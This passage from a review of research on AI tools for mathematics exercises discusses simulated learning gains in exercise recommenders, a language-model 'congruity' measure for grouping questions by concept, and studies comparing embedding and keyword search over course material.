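ExRec's learning gains are simulated. The researchers took the first 100 answers of 2,048 students and had the software recommend ten more exercises to each. The knowledge tracing model simulated the students' answers to these exercises and calculated how much each student had learned. Random exercises produced little or no gain, while the best recommenders produced much larger gains. As with KT4EQG, the researchers used the same model to train and evaluate the system, so the gains may not carry over to real students.

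The simulation also cannot detect faulty questions. In one test, Ozyurt and colleagues had GPT-4o write three new exercises for every existing one, and some recommenders did better with the larger bank. One of the two generated exercises they print has Alice shopping for a charity event. It then gives the quantities that Eddie wants to buy and asks how much "he" will spend if Alice gets a 10 per cent discount. The answer is 1,593 yuan if Alice and Eddie are the same person, which a student might guess but the stem does not state. The simulated student receives only the stem's embedding, so this exercise could look as useful as a sound one.

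### Would the two questions appear on the same worksheet?

KCluster measures similarity without asking for labels first. Wei and colleagues start from the idea that questions on the same concept tend to appear together, for example on a worksheet. A language model can estimate how probable a text is, both alone and after another text. If one question makes another much more probable, the two probably belong together. They call this measure congruity:

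congruity(s, t) = ½ [log P(s | t) − log P(s) + log P(t | s) − log P(t)]

P(s) is the probability of question s by itself, and P(s | t) is its probability after question t. Suppose log P(s) is −40 and log P(s | t) is −32, while log P(t) is −38 and log P(t | s) is −32. The gains are 8 and 6, so the congruity is their average, 7. A value near zero means neither question makes the other more likely. The method then groups congruent questions and gives each group the concept label of its most central question, which removes many near-duplicate labels.

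Wei and colleagues compared these groups with experts' groups and with groups based on cosine similarity. On a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, congruity scored 0.46 and 0.44 on two sets of e-learning questions, and cosine similarity scored 0.35 on both. On the 10,701 school questions, cosine similarity scored slightly higher on that measure (0.69 to 0.66), but congruity did better on four of the study's six measures.

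Congruity also predicted students' answers slightly better than the experts' labels did. In one course, the typical prediction error fell from 0.4236 to 0.4227. Wei and colleagues call this difference significant based on 50 random splits of the same data from 39 students, but the splits are not independent, so the test overstates the strength of the evidence. None of the three datasets covered mathematics.

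A label that is too broad, like "linear functions", can hide students' progress. Students in the e-learning course seemed to make no progress on a concept called "apply evidence", even after ten attempts. But when KCluster split its questions into four smaller concepts, the error rate on two of them was close to zero after four attempts. The researchers examined 14 such concepts, and this was the only one where the new groups clearly improved predictions.

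The worksheet idea has a drawback for choosing quiz questions. A worksheet on fractions may well put 1/7 + 3/7 just before 1/2 + 1/3, so the two could be highly congruent even though they test different skills. The method is also slow for large banks because it has to run the model on every pair of questions in both orders. That means about 114 million runs for 10,701 questions, and it would mean about a trillion for a million questions.

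### What searches of course text suggest

Two studies from 2026 tested search on real course material. The material was explanatory text rather than question banks, so the results are only indirect evidence about finding exercises.

In *Comparing RAG and GraphRAG for Page-Level Retrieval Question Answering*, Chen, Li and colleagues tested searches on 477 questions about an undergraduate mathematics textbook. GPT-4o mini wrote each question from a single page, and the researchers measured how often a search ranked that page first. The best of five embedding models did so for 68.6 per cent of the questions. BM25, a standard keyword method that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, did so for 57.9 per cent, more than three of the five models. BM25 needs no training or special hardware.

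The questions and their pages had 72 per cent of their words in common, which helps a keyword search. Questions that students put in their own words would share fewer. Still, the result is a reason to try a keyword search before anything more elaborate, particularly in mathematics, where terms such as "surjective" have few synonyms.

When the best model returned the wrong page, that page was within two pages of the right one in 46 per cent of cases. Chen and colleagues regard such near misses as useful to students, and for reading they probably are. In a quiz, however, a near miss gives the student an exercise on a neighbouring concept, which would distort an estimate of their mastery. Having GPT-4o mini reorder the top five pages lowered the share of right pages in first place from 68.6 to 59.3 per cent, and GPT-4o mini sometimes named pages that the search had not returned.

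The kind of request can matter as much as the search method. Brisson, Segarra and Smits (2026), in *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course*, tested an embedding search on 195 questions that 24 students had asked in a French database course. The search put the type of passage needed for a good answer among its first 15 results for 89 per cent of requests to define a concept, 58 per cent of requests to explain one, and 14 per cent (3 of 21) of requests to compare two. It did even worse on a larger set of comparison questions written by the instructor.

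Brisson and colleagues explain that a comparison passage relates two particular concepts, and that a single embedding of the request can't express this condition. Their assistant first identifies the kind of request and the concepts, then fetches passages by label. This works only if it identifies both correctly. A set of hand-written rules was right about 73 per cent of the concept-and-request pairs it identified, but gave no answer for two thirds of the questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered nearly all of them, and 60 per cent of its pairs were right.

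Requests for exercises often exclude a concept. For example, a teacher may want exercises on linear functions that do not involve distances, because the class has not covered distances yet. An embedding of that request would probably land close to exercises about distances, since the request mentions them. A filter on labels can exclude those exercises exactly, provided a person or program has recorded that the exercise with A and B needs the distance from a point to a line. The long lists of concepts that GPT-4o writes from a worked solution suit this purpose, though they are a poor guide to an exercise's main topic. The software could use the full list to rule exercises out and a single target concept to choose among the rest.
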